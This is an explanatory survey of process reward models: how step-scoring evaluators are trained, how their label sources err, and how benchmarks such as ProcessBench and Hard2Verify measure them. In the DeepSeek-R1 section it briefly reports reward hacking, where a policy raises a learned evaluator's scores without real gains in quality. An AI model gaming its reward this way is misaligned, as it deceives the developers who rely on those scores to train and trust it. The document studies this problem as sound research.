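# How the reliability of external process evaluators limits process rewards

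## What a process evaluator is and how its scores train a model

Developers teach language models to reason largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A *process reward* scores each step of the written solution. Mathematics problems usually come with an answer key, but rarely with one for the steps, so a process reward needs a *process evaluator*, a system separate from the model being trained that reads the steps and scores them. The evaluator is usually a language model too, and it makes mistakes. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) write in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a system trained this way is "only as reliable as the reward model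 itself".

The model in training is the *policy*, and a *step* is one sentence, line or paragraph of its solution that receives its own score. Take this problem. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens. The teachers keep 15 pens, and three classes share the rest equally. Each class already had 4 pens. How many does each class have now? The answer is 19, and the policy writes:

1. Five boxes of 12 pens make 5 × 12 = 60 pens.
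2. The teachers keep 15, which leaves 60 − 15 = 45.
3. Three classes share 45 pens, so each gets 45 ÷ 3 = 16.
4. Each class already had 4, so it now has 16 + 4 = 20.

The outcome reward for this solution is 0, which applies to the two sound steps as well as the bad one. A perfect evaluator would give the first three steps process rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The score for step 4 depends on convention, because its sum is right but starts from a wrong number. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted everything from the first major mistake onwards as wrong. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step, so step 4 would have had no label. If step 4 had read 16 + 4 = 19, the two errors would have cancelled and the solution would have received an outcome reward of 1.

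### Kinds of evaluator

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a language model with further training that makes it output a number for each step. Given a problem $x$ and the steps so far $s_1,\dots,s_t$, it produces a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes that score towards a label $y_t$ (1 for a right step, 0 for a wrong one) by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\,y_t \log r_t-(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t).$$

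Under this formula, a score of 0.9 on a wrong step gives a loss of 2.3 and a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The labels come from people or another model, and either source is called the *teacher*.

A *judge* is a general language model without this special training that is prompted to give a verdict or score. A *critic* writes out what is wrong with a solution and may also score it. For step 3, it might write that 3 × 15 = 45, so each class gets 15. If the critique ends in "yes" or "no", the score can be calculated by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some reasoning tasks, evaluators that write before they score choose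 better among candidate solutions than models that give only a number and are built on the same base model. Evaluators that write first also take longer to produce each score.

### What a score can mean

Two evaluators can give the same step different scores and both be right, because they can measure different things. A *correctness* score measures whether the step is true and follows from the earlier ones. A *value* score, $V_t$, is the probability that a given model reaches the right answer if it continues from step $t$. A *progress* score is the change in that probability from the previous step, $V_t - V_{t-1}$.

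Builders cannot observe $V_t$ directly, so they estimate it. A *completer* model continues the partial solution $K$ times, and a program checks the final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to turn the results into a label. The soft estimate is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard estimate is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. If six of ten continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.6 and the hard label is 1.

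Here are four possible third steps for the pens problem, with made-up probabilities. The success probability after step 2 is 0.90.

| Third step | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ÷ 3 = 15, so each class gets 15 | yes | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| Three classes have 45 pens to share | yes | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 45 pens are 3 full boxes and 9 loose pens | yes | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 45 ÷ 3 = 16, so each class gets 16 | no | 0.20 | −0.70 |

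The remark about full boxes scores differently under each of the three meanings. Its correctness score is 1 because it is true. Its value score is 0.60 because the policy still succeeds more often than not. But its progress score is clearly negative, because the remark makes the policy more likely to hand each class a box and forget the loose pens. An output of 0.60 is therefore correct for an evaluator meant to predict success, but a sizeable error for one meant to check arithmetic.

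Researchers disagree about whether a step reward should measure progress towards a right answer or the correctness of the step itself. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for progress, because they see step rewards as a way to help the policy find right answers, and it may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "PRM" only for a model that checks the current step, and calls a model that predicts future success a value model. Training a PRM on completer estimates mixes the two, which the paper warns may limit how well the PRM performs and generalises.

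### One round of training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used way to turn scores into changes in the policy. An older method, PPO, commonly trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy (Yang, Fu and colleagues, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). GRPO drops the second network and compares solutions to the same problem with one another.

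A round begins with the policy writing a group of $G$ solutions to one problem. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, used 16 per problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Suppose there are four solutions to the pens problem, and the trainer takes each solution's lowest step score as its reward. The rewards might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, with 0.2 going to the solution that contains 45 ÷ 3 = 16. The trainer then computes a *group-normalised advantage* for each:

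$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the advantages are +0.69, +0.34, +0.69 and −1.71. The update makes the first three solutions more probable and the fourth less probable, in proportion to their advantages. To limit the change, clipping removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy. The policy then writes new solutions for the next round.

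This example shows how closely the update follows the evaluator's scores. The second solution gets half the advantage of the first because of a difference of 0.1, which may be only noise. If all four rewards had been equal, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the problem. With outcome rewards, this happens whenever a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, which is one reason to use step scores.

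Reducing each solution to one number also discards the evaluator's information about individual steps, so training makes the sound steps 1 and 2 less likely along with step 3. Using a separate score for each step requires a different implementation, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Setlur and colleagues weight each step by the policy's own probability of success after that step, plus a constant times the step's progress score. They measure progress with a separate model because measuring it with the policy's own success probabilities would produce exactly the same update as the outcome reward alone.

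Scores also have uses that don't change the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes N solutions and the evaluator picks one. Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, which they read as the probability that every step is right. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference. *Beam search* uses the evaluator while solutions are still being written. It keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores them all and keeps the best few. Which steps it keeps depends on what the score measures. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, the search can keep only two partial solutions. Ranking by value keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raised it by 0.20, only because the worse step started from a better position. Developers also use evaluators to filter model-written solutions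 before training on them.

### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

A *false acceptance* is a wrong step that the evaluator scores as right, and a *false alarm* is a right step that it scores as wrong. Papers on reinforcement learning call these false positives and false negatives. Both terms also apply to whole answers. Lightman and colleagues give an example of a false acceptance by their best PRM. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags match again. The PRM accepted a step that counted five ways to swap balls of the same colour. There are ten, because Bob can return either of the two balls he then holds of the colour Alice gave him.

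Suppose an evaluator passes or fails 1,000 steps that experts have already marked, with these invented counts:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong steps | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong steps that the evaluator accepts, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it rejects, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Its accuracy is 86%, but an evaluator that accepted every step would reach 80%. Youden's index, $J$, corrects for this by subtracting both error rates from one, which here gives 1 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.60. A perfect evaluator has a $J$ of 1, and one that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has a $J$ of 0.

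AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. With only "accept" and "reject" as scores, the evaluator above orders 63% of pairs correctly (0.9 × 0.7), orders 3% the wrong way round, and ties on the other 34%. Its AUC is therefore 0.80, where chance is 0.50. Most evaluators output finer scores, and the user picks the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false alarms, and it usually changes $J$, while AUC depends only on the ranking. Neither $J$ nor AUC measures *calibration*, which is whether steps scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

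### From the first comparison to DeepSeek-R1

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter policy. A policy that imitated worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, close to the 23.5% for one trained on final answers alone. Their reasoning differed more, as human raters found a wrong step in 11.4% of the imitation policy's correct solutions and 19.8% of the other's. Training and selecting solutions with a process reward model (PRM) cut this rate to 3.8%, but a reward model trained only on final answers did as well (3.4%), and the raters disagreed too much to rank the two. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems, models built on GPT-4 and about 800,000 human step labels, which they released as PRM800K. Choosing among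 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and its lead over an outcome-trained reward model widened with the number of samples. They deliberately did not train the solution-writing model on these scores, so their study shows that step scores help select whole solutions but does not test how the scores would work as rewards.

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. The paper, from January 2025, lists three obstacles. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since labels from models may be poor and human labeling does not scale. Third, a learned evaluator leads to *reward hacking*, in which its scores rise but real quality does not, and retraining it takes substantial resources. DeepSeek avoided learned outcome models on reasoning tasks for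 the same reason. It trained R1-Zero, which started from a 671-billion-parameter model, with fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can be enough where a program can check the answer, but weaker evidence against PRMs, because DeepSeek gave reasons for its failed attempt but no measurements. The company cautioned that the failure did not prove the approach unworkable, and said PRMs were good at reranking finished answers and guiding search.

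### Current uses

Surveys from 2026 show much the same division. In the current version of their survey, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than outcome models for selection and search when reliable step scores are available. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better. Mathematics and code can rely on answer keys and test suites. For open-ended work, where no exact check exists, Yang and colleagues describe learned reward models and judges as the way to extend feedback. Zheng and colleagues list step-level evaluators used well beyond mathematics, including systems that find and repair faulty intermediate code, filter the action sequences of web-browsing agents, and supply training data for medical reasoning.

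Recent designs that use step scores in training tend not to rely on them alone. *VeriGate* (2026), which adds step-level supervision to GRPO behind a verifier, calls naive reliance on PRMs as the main reward problematic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned evaluator with checks that a program can run on each step. Because human step labels are so expensive, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge steps by rewarding only its verdict on the whole solution. Labelling steps is even harder for agents. A division is right or wrong when the policy writes it down, but whether a click on a web page was a good move may become clear only when the task ends, so evaluators for agents have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome.

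## How errors in the training labels become errors of the evaluator

A PRM learns to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. The harm from a wrong label depends on whether the PRM can predict it. If the PRM cannot tell a group of steps apart and gives them all the same score, its average cross-entropy loss on them is lowest when that score equals the share the teacher labelled "correct". So when a teacher mislabels one sound step in ten at random, training pulls the scores of sound steps towards 0.9, and the PRM still accepts them. But if the teacher mislabels most sound steps of one recognisable kind, such as steps on hard geometry problems, the PRM scores that kind low and repeats the mistake on new solutions. Human annotators, completers and judges each produce their own pattern of mistakes.

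### Human annotators

Researchers usually check other labels against PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, which also contain mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) notes that OpenAI chose annotators who agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That figure is a worst case inferred from the selection rule, and the true error rate may be much lower.

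The annotators marked each step good, neutral or bad, so anyone training a PRM on these labels has to decide how to treat "neutral". One 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained with neutral steps counted as right, has an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which models must find the first wrong step in a solution. (F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones.) Pisano and Navigli trained the same base model on the same dataset, but they kept neutral as a separate level and fitted the score by regression. Their PRM has an average F1 of 60.6. They changed both the labels and the loss, so the gain could come from either.

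### Repeated completion

Human labels cost too much to collect for every new kind of problem. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a completer, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote eight continuations from each step. The step counted as right if any of them reached the known answer. This method labeled the steps of about 440,000 solutions. Step rewards from the resulting PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter policy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while a reward model trained on final answers raised it to 81.8%.

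To check the automatic labels, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, 86% of the automatic labels matched the hand labels. The test was favourable because the steps came from GSM8K's training set, and the completer had trained on an expanded version of that set. A completer that had never seen the test questions produced markedly worse labels. Accuracy also fell with more than four continuations, which Wang and colleagues attributed to false acceptances.

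The arithmetic of the rule explains that fall. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ continuations succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step on a hard problem. With eight continuations, the rule labels this step wrong whenever all eight fail, which happens with probability $0.9^8$, or 43% of the time. At 50% success, the figure is only 0.4%. The completer might also succeed 10% of the time from a wrong step, perhaps by noticing the error and correcting it. The rule then labels the wrong step right 57% of the time, as often as the sound step, because the label depends on $p$, which reflects the completer's ability as well as the step's soundness.

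Sampling more continuations does not solve this. The following table is for a hypothetical completer that succeeds 50% of the time from sound steps and 10% of the time from wrong steps.

| Continuations per step | Sound steps labelled wrong | Wrong steps labelled right | $J$ of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 57% | 0.43 |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 81% | 0.19 |
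| 64 | almost none | 99.9% | 0.00 |

Requiring two successes out of eight would cut false acceptances in this example from 57% to 19%, but it would mislabel 81% of correct steps on hard problems where the completer succeeds 10% of the time. The Qwen team at Alibaba tried every threshold from one-eighth to seven-eighths in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, and the resulting PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. The team kept the rule that a step counts as correct if any completion succeeds.

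That rule treats one success in eight the same as eight in eight, although one success is much weaker evidence. If every value of $p$ is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of $p$ is 0.2 after one success and 0.9 after eight. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes a similar model for evaluators that read images as well as text, and concludes that "right" labels based on few successes are the least reliable.

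The labels are much less than 86% accurate on problems harder than GSM8K. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to label PRM800K's test steps under the any-success rule, and compared the results with human labels. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. It did not rise with model size, as the general-purpose 32-billion model reached 63% and a 1.5-billion model specialised in mathematics reached 67%.

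*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined where these errors fall by running four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. On problems that a completer rarely solved, it tended to place the first error too early, because its continuations failed even from correct steps. The stronger completers also placed the error too late on problems they usually solved, because they corrected the first error and failed only after several more.

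Ding and colleagues correct for this by dividing a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, with a maximum of 1. If the completer solves a problem 20% of the time from scratch and 20% of the time after a given step, the step has done no harm and gets a label of 1. If the rate falls from 80% to 20%, the label is 0.25. They apply this to the steps just before the point where every continuation fails, and use the any-success rule elsewhere. A sound step still gets a label of zero if all eight continuations from it fail, so they label flawed solutions only for problems that the completer solves often enough. This leaves the hardest problems out of the training data. Together these changes raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

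A judge can remove some of the false acceptances. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a 7-billion-parameter judge checked each successful continuation and discounted it if a later step explicitly corrected the step under test. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 69%, and a PRM trained on the corrected labels reached an F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. A second stage replaced labels that differed sharply from the PRM's scores with those scores and retrained the PRM, which raised F1 to 57.4. This stage assumes that such differences usually come from bad labels. If they don't, it could entrench the PRM's own mistakes, but the gain on human-marked solutions suggests that it mostly removed bad labels here.

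### A judge as the teacher

A judge can also label the steps directly. The Qwen team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by repeated completion and once with a 72-billion-parameter judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. The judge analysed each paragraph in turn and stopped at the first error. The team also trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and another on the older Math-Shepherd data. All four PRMs had 7 billion parameters. The last two columns of the table cover OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems within ProcessBench.

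| Labels | Training examples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | First error found in flawed solutions | Flawless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Completion (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The comparison between judge and completion labels is the cleanest because only the labels differ. The PRM trained on Qwen's completion labels rejected most flawless olympiad solutions, as one would expect if those labels often marked correct steps on hard problems as wrong. The PRM trained on the judge's labels rejected almost none, but missed three-quarters of the errors. Completion labels do not always make a PRM reject correct solutions, since the labels in the Math-Shepherd row also came from repeated completion, but the PRM trained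 on them accepted nearly everything. Completion labels also did best on the easiest problems, with an F1 of 74.0 on GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's.

Training on human labels gave the best results overall, with less than a third as many examples. But this advantage is harder to interpret because the human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, contains different solutions, written by a different model.

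The ranking reversed when the same PRMs chose among eight whole solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy. The PRM trained on Qwen's completion labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. Wang and colleagues had earlier found their own labels better than PRM800K in the same kind of test. Best-of-N counts only final answers, which completion labels teach a PRM to predict. Annotators at Qwen found that the policy often reached a right answer through flawed steps, especially on harder problems, and best-of-N gives an evaluator no credit for marking such solutions down. The differences were small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers did better than all four PRMs, at 66.2%.

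The best way to combine the step scores also depended on the source of the labels. With completion labels, the last step's score selected better solutions than the product or the minimum of all the scores, while with judge or human labels, the product and the minimum worked better. When a PRM has learned to predict success, its prediction at the last step is based on the whole solution, so its earlier predictions, which are based on less of the solution, add little. In several publicly released PRMs, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that these PRMs were mainly scoring the answer.

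A judge may miss an error on one reading that it would catch on a second. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model verify each step several times independently, without access to the right answer, and combined the verdicts. PRMs trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for PRMs trained on labels made with access to the answer. Combining verdicts removes mistakes that vary between readings, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

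### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Completers and judges go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is evidence that a label is right. As a hypothetical example, suppose that completion correctly locates the first error in 60% of solutions and the judge does so in 65%, independently of each other, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong place 20% of the time. They then agree on about 42% of solutions, and 93% of those labels are right. Real errors are not independent, because both methods make more errors on hard problems.

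*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* applied this *consensus filtering* to the 860,000 solutions and kept the roughly 40% for which both methods put the first error in the same place. On ProcessBench, the resulting PRM clearly beat the one trained on all the completion labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter therefore corrected completion labels well, but its main advantage over the judge alone was that it reduced the amount of training data needed.

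On 3 million unfiltered examples, soft labels (the fraction of continuations that succeed) and hard labels gave similar results, but hard labels did much better after the filter had cut the set to 1.5 million. The Qwen team explains that a sound step is correct even if a completer later stumbles, so labelling it 0.6 blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps that the PRM has to learn. They add that eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

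The team's final PRMs, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 61.9. But on solutions that reached the right answer through a wrong step, the two PRMs found the error only 54% and 58% of the time, and every other public PRM in the comparison found it less than half the time. A process evaluator is most needed for these solutions because an outcome reward gives them full marks. Yang and colleagues still say that automatic step labels are liable to be worse than human and judge labels, and that consensus filtering is a partial remedy.

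### Too few wrong steps

A PRM can learn a bias even if every label is correct. Flawed solutions usually begin with several right steps, and many datasets drop the steps after the first error. In such a dataset, a solution that first goes wrong at step 7 contributes six right steps and one wrong one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are right, although only 14.2% of its solutions are right throughout.

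Training with cross-entropy turns this imbalance into false acceptances. If a PRM cannot distinguish plausible errors from sound steps, and 73% of the steps it confuses are right, it minimises its loss by scoring them all 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, all the errors among them pass. On *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of labelled steps, most open PRMs were biased towards positive scores, some so strongly that they did worse than random guessing. Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps there and rejected only 4.3% of the right ones.

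Label imbalance is probably not the whole cause. That PRM was trained on Qwen's filtered data, whereas the count of right and wrong steps comes from PRM800K. GPT-4o, which was not trained as a PRM, also accepted 42% of the wrong steps. Another PRM, GenPRM-7B, made the opposite error and rejected almost half of the right steps.

The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps. Each pair offers a right step and a wrong step after the same beginning of a solution, and the loss is

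$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and every pair contains one step of each kind, so the PRM gains nothing by scoring everything high.

PRM800K yields only about 26,000 such pairs. To make more, the team took later steps from the same solution and presented them as wrong next steps. In the pens problem, "each class now has 19 pens" is true, but it comes too early if it directly follows "5 × 12 = 60". Adding these pairs brought the total to about 220,000 without new human labels. It also changed what a low score means, because the PRM learns to penalise true statements that skip ahead. Before training, the team discarded the pairs in which the wrong step outscored the right one as too hard to learn from reliably, although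 these are the most serious cases of the error that PRISM is meant to fix.

PRISM cut the false-acceptance rate on *PRMBench* from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. $J$ rose from 0.26 to 0.40, so the PRM did more than apply a stricter threshold. The loss and the extra pairs worked best together. Paired training on 12,000 examples lowered the false-acceptance rate only to 61.1%, and the extra data with the ordinary loss lowered it only to 67.0%.

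Agrawal and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because they consider them less harmful. They prove a result about whole answers, for best-of-N selection with an evaluator that only passes or fails each one. With false acceptances and no false alarms, accuracy has a ceiling below 100% however many solutions the policy writes. With false alarms and no false acceptances, it still approaches 100%. But real evaluators make both errors. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers is right, $\alpha$ is the false-acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false-alarm rate, the ceiling is the share of accepted answers that are right:

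$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is above zero, false alarms also lower the ceiling. PRISM's trade still raises it by this formula, from 37% to 44% if whole answers had the error rates measured on steps and 30% of them were right.

The evidence from training is more limited. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K when it used PRISM's scores, compared with 31.2% when it used scores from Qwen's PRM. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it reached 15.8% with PRISM and 14.2% with Qwen's PRM. Of the other four benchmarks, accuracy with PRISM was slightly lower on two, higher on one and zero on the last, where it was also zero with Qwen's PRM.

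### Problems whose steps a program can check

For some problems, a program can label every step exactly. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, written in a formal language that specifies the starting state, the goal and the conditions for each move. A planner that always finds a shortest solution classified each possible move. An illegal move scores 0, and a move that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25. A move that requires returning to an earlier state scores 0.5. Any other legal move scores 1 if it is part of a shortest solution and 0.75 if it is not. The method produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 types of puzzle, using ordinary processors and no continuations from a language model.

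These labels are exact about the puzzle, but they combine correctness with progress. A legal move that has to be undone loses half its reward, even though it is not false in the way that 45 ÷ 3 = 16 is. Pisano and Navigli added the puzzle data to three existing sources of supervision and tested the resulting PRMs on mathematics (ProcessBench) and on the non-mathematical subjects in the MR-Ben benchmark, which include biology, medicine and logic. All the PRMs below have about 7 billion parameters, and the scores are average F1.

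| Original training | Mathematics, before and after | Other subjects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd labels | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| PRM800K labels | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Qwen's finished PRM | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

The PRMs trained on the weakest labels improved most, and the strongest PRM barely improved in mathematics. This is consistent with exact labels making up for noise in the others. But the additional data also added about 800,000 steps to the training sets, so some of the gain may come from quantity. On the hardest mathematics problems, the PRM800K version got slightly worse, from 53.2 to 51.6, because it rejected more flawless solutions.

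Exact labels do not guarantee transfer to ordinary reasoning. Qwen's PRM improved from 30.7 to 91.2 on puzzles, which included a type left out of training, but it improved far less on every other subject. The puzzle steps follow fixed sentence templates, so Pisano and Navigli recommend mixing them with naturally written solutions. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, other researchers train step evaluators with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Both approaches need problems that a program can read, and Pisano and Navigli leave it to future work to translate everyday problems into that form automatically.

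## How often evaluators find the wrong step

Until late 2024, researchers usually rated a PRM by how well it did at best-of-N selection. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected in *ProcessBench* that this does not show in detail how a PRM assesses steps, and that the result depends heavily on the model that writes the solutions.

An evaluator can pass this test without finding a single error. Suppose the policy writes two solutions to the pens problem, and both contain the wrong step 45 ÷ 3 = 16. The first continues with 16 + 4 = 20. The second makes another error, 16 + 4 = 19, and so reaches the right answer. If the evaluator scores every step of the first at 0.80 and every step of the second at 0.85, it chooses the second, which counts as a success under best-of-2. But at a threshold of 0.5, it has accepted every wrong step in both solutions.

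A strong policy also inflates any evaluator's best-of-N score. If seven of eight attempts are right, a random pick succeeds 87.5% of the time. Best-of-N also ignores how the evaluator ranks solutions below its top choice, whereas a GRPO update uses the score of every solution in the group. This helps explain why best-of-N reversed the ranking of the Qwen team's PRMs.

### Locating the first error

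ProcessBench tests whether an evaluator can name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Steps after the first error don't count, which avoids the question of how to mark step 4 of the pens solution. Up to five annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked each solution with the help of a reference solution, and three had to agree. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions along the way, mostly for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the steps that are hardest to judge.

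Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator names exactly the first wrong step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

An evaluator that passes everything has $a=0$ and $b=1$, so its F1 is 0 although the ordinary average is 50%. F1 is also below the average in less extreme cases. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, a general model from Meta, found 29.0% of the first errors on the Omni-MATH part and passed 88.0% of the sound solutions. The average of the two is 58.5%, but the F1 is 43.6%. Flagging a flawed solution at the wrong step counts as a miss, so $a$ can be lower than one minus the false-acceptance rate, and F1 cannot be converted into $J$.

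These were some of the scores at launch in December 2024:

| Evaluator | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7 billion | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7 billion | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

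The last two are reasoning models, which write at length before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues attribute prompted models' lead over PRMs to this extra reasoning. Every evaluator did worse on harder problems. The Skywork PRM's drop is partly an artefact, because the team chose its threshold to maximise its GSM8K score.

The policy's solutions with a right final answer are also more likely to contain a wrong step when the problems are harder. The share that did was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

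Small general models have improved greatly since then. Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.6 at launch, even with a majority vote over eight attempts. Zhou and colleagues measured 65.9 for its successor, Qwen3-8B, with the same basic prompt and one attempt, and 72.3 with their best method. Specialised PRMs have improved less. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 78.3 in 2025, and a Qwen PRM still had the best overall result in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), although the paper's new method beat it on the MATH problems. The 2026 scores from Zhou and colleagues are all for open models and are well below o1-mini's 87.9, so they do not show how well the strongest current models would do.

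### Harder problems and stricter grading

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests evaluators on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, so an evaluator cannot simply compare the result with a memorized answer. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions.

Under the strict grading used, a step was wrong if it contained a mistake, built on an earlier mistake, or relied on a result without enough justification. Step 4 of the pens solution would be wrong by this standard. In all, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

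Evaluators on this benchmark have to find the first error, as in ProcessBench, and separately judge every step. Pandit and colleagues score the step judgments by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives $J$. The table shows the available scores on both benchmarks, from Pandit and colleagues and from earlier tests.

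| Evaluator | ProcessBench, first error (F1) | Hard2Verify, first error (F1) | Hard2Verify, every step ($J$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 | 0.56 |
| Qwen's PRM, 72 billion | 78.3 | 37.3 | 0.12 |
| Qwen's PRM, 7 billion | 73.5 | 32.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general model | 61.2 | 16.4 | 0.12 |
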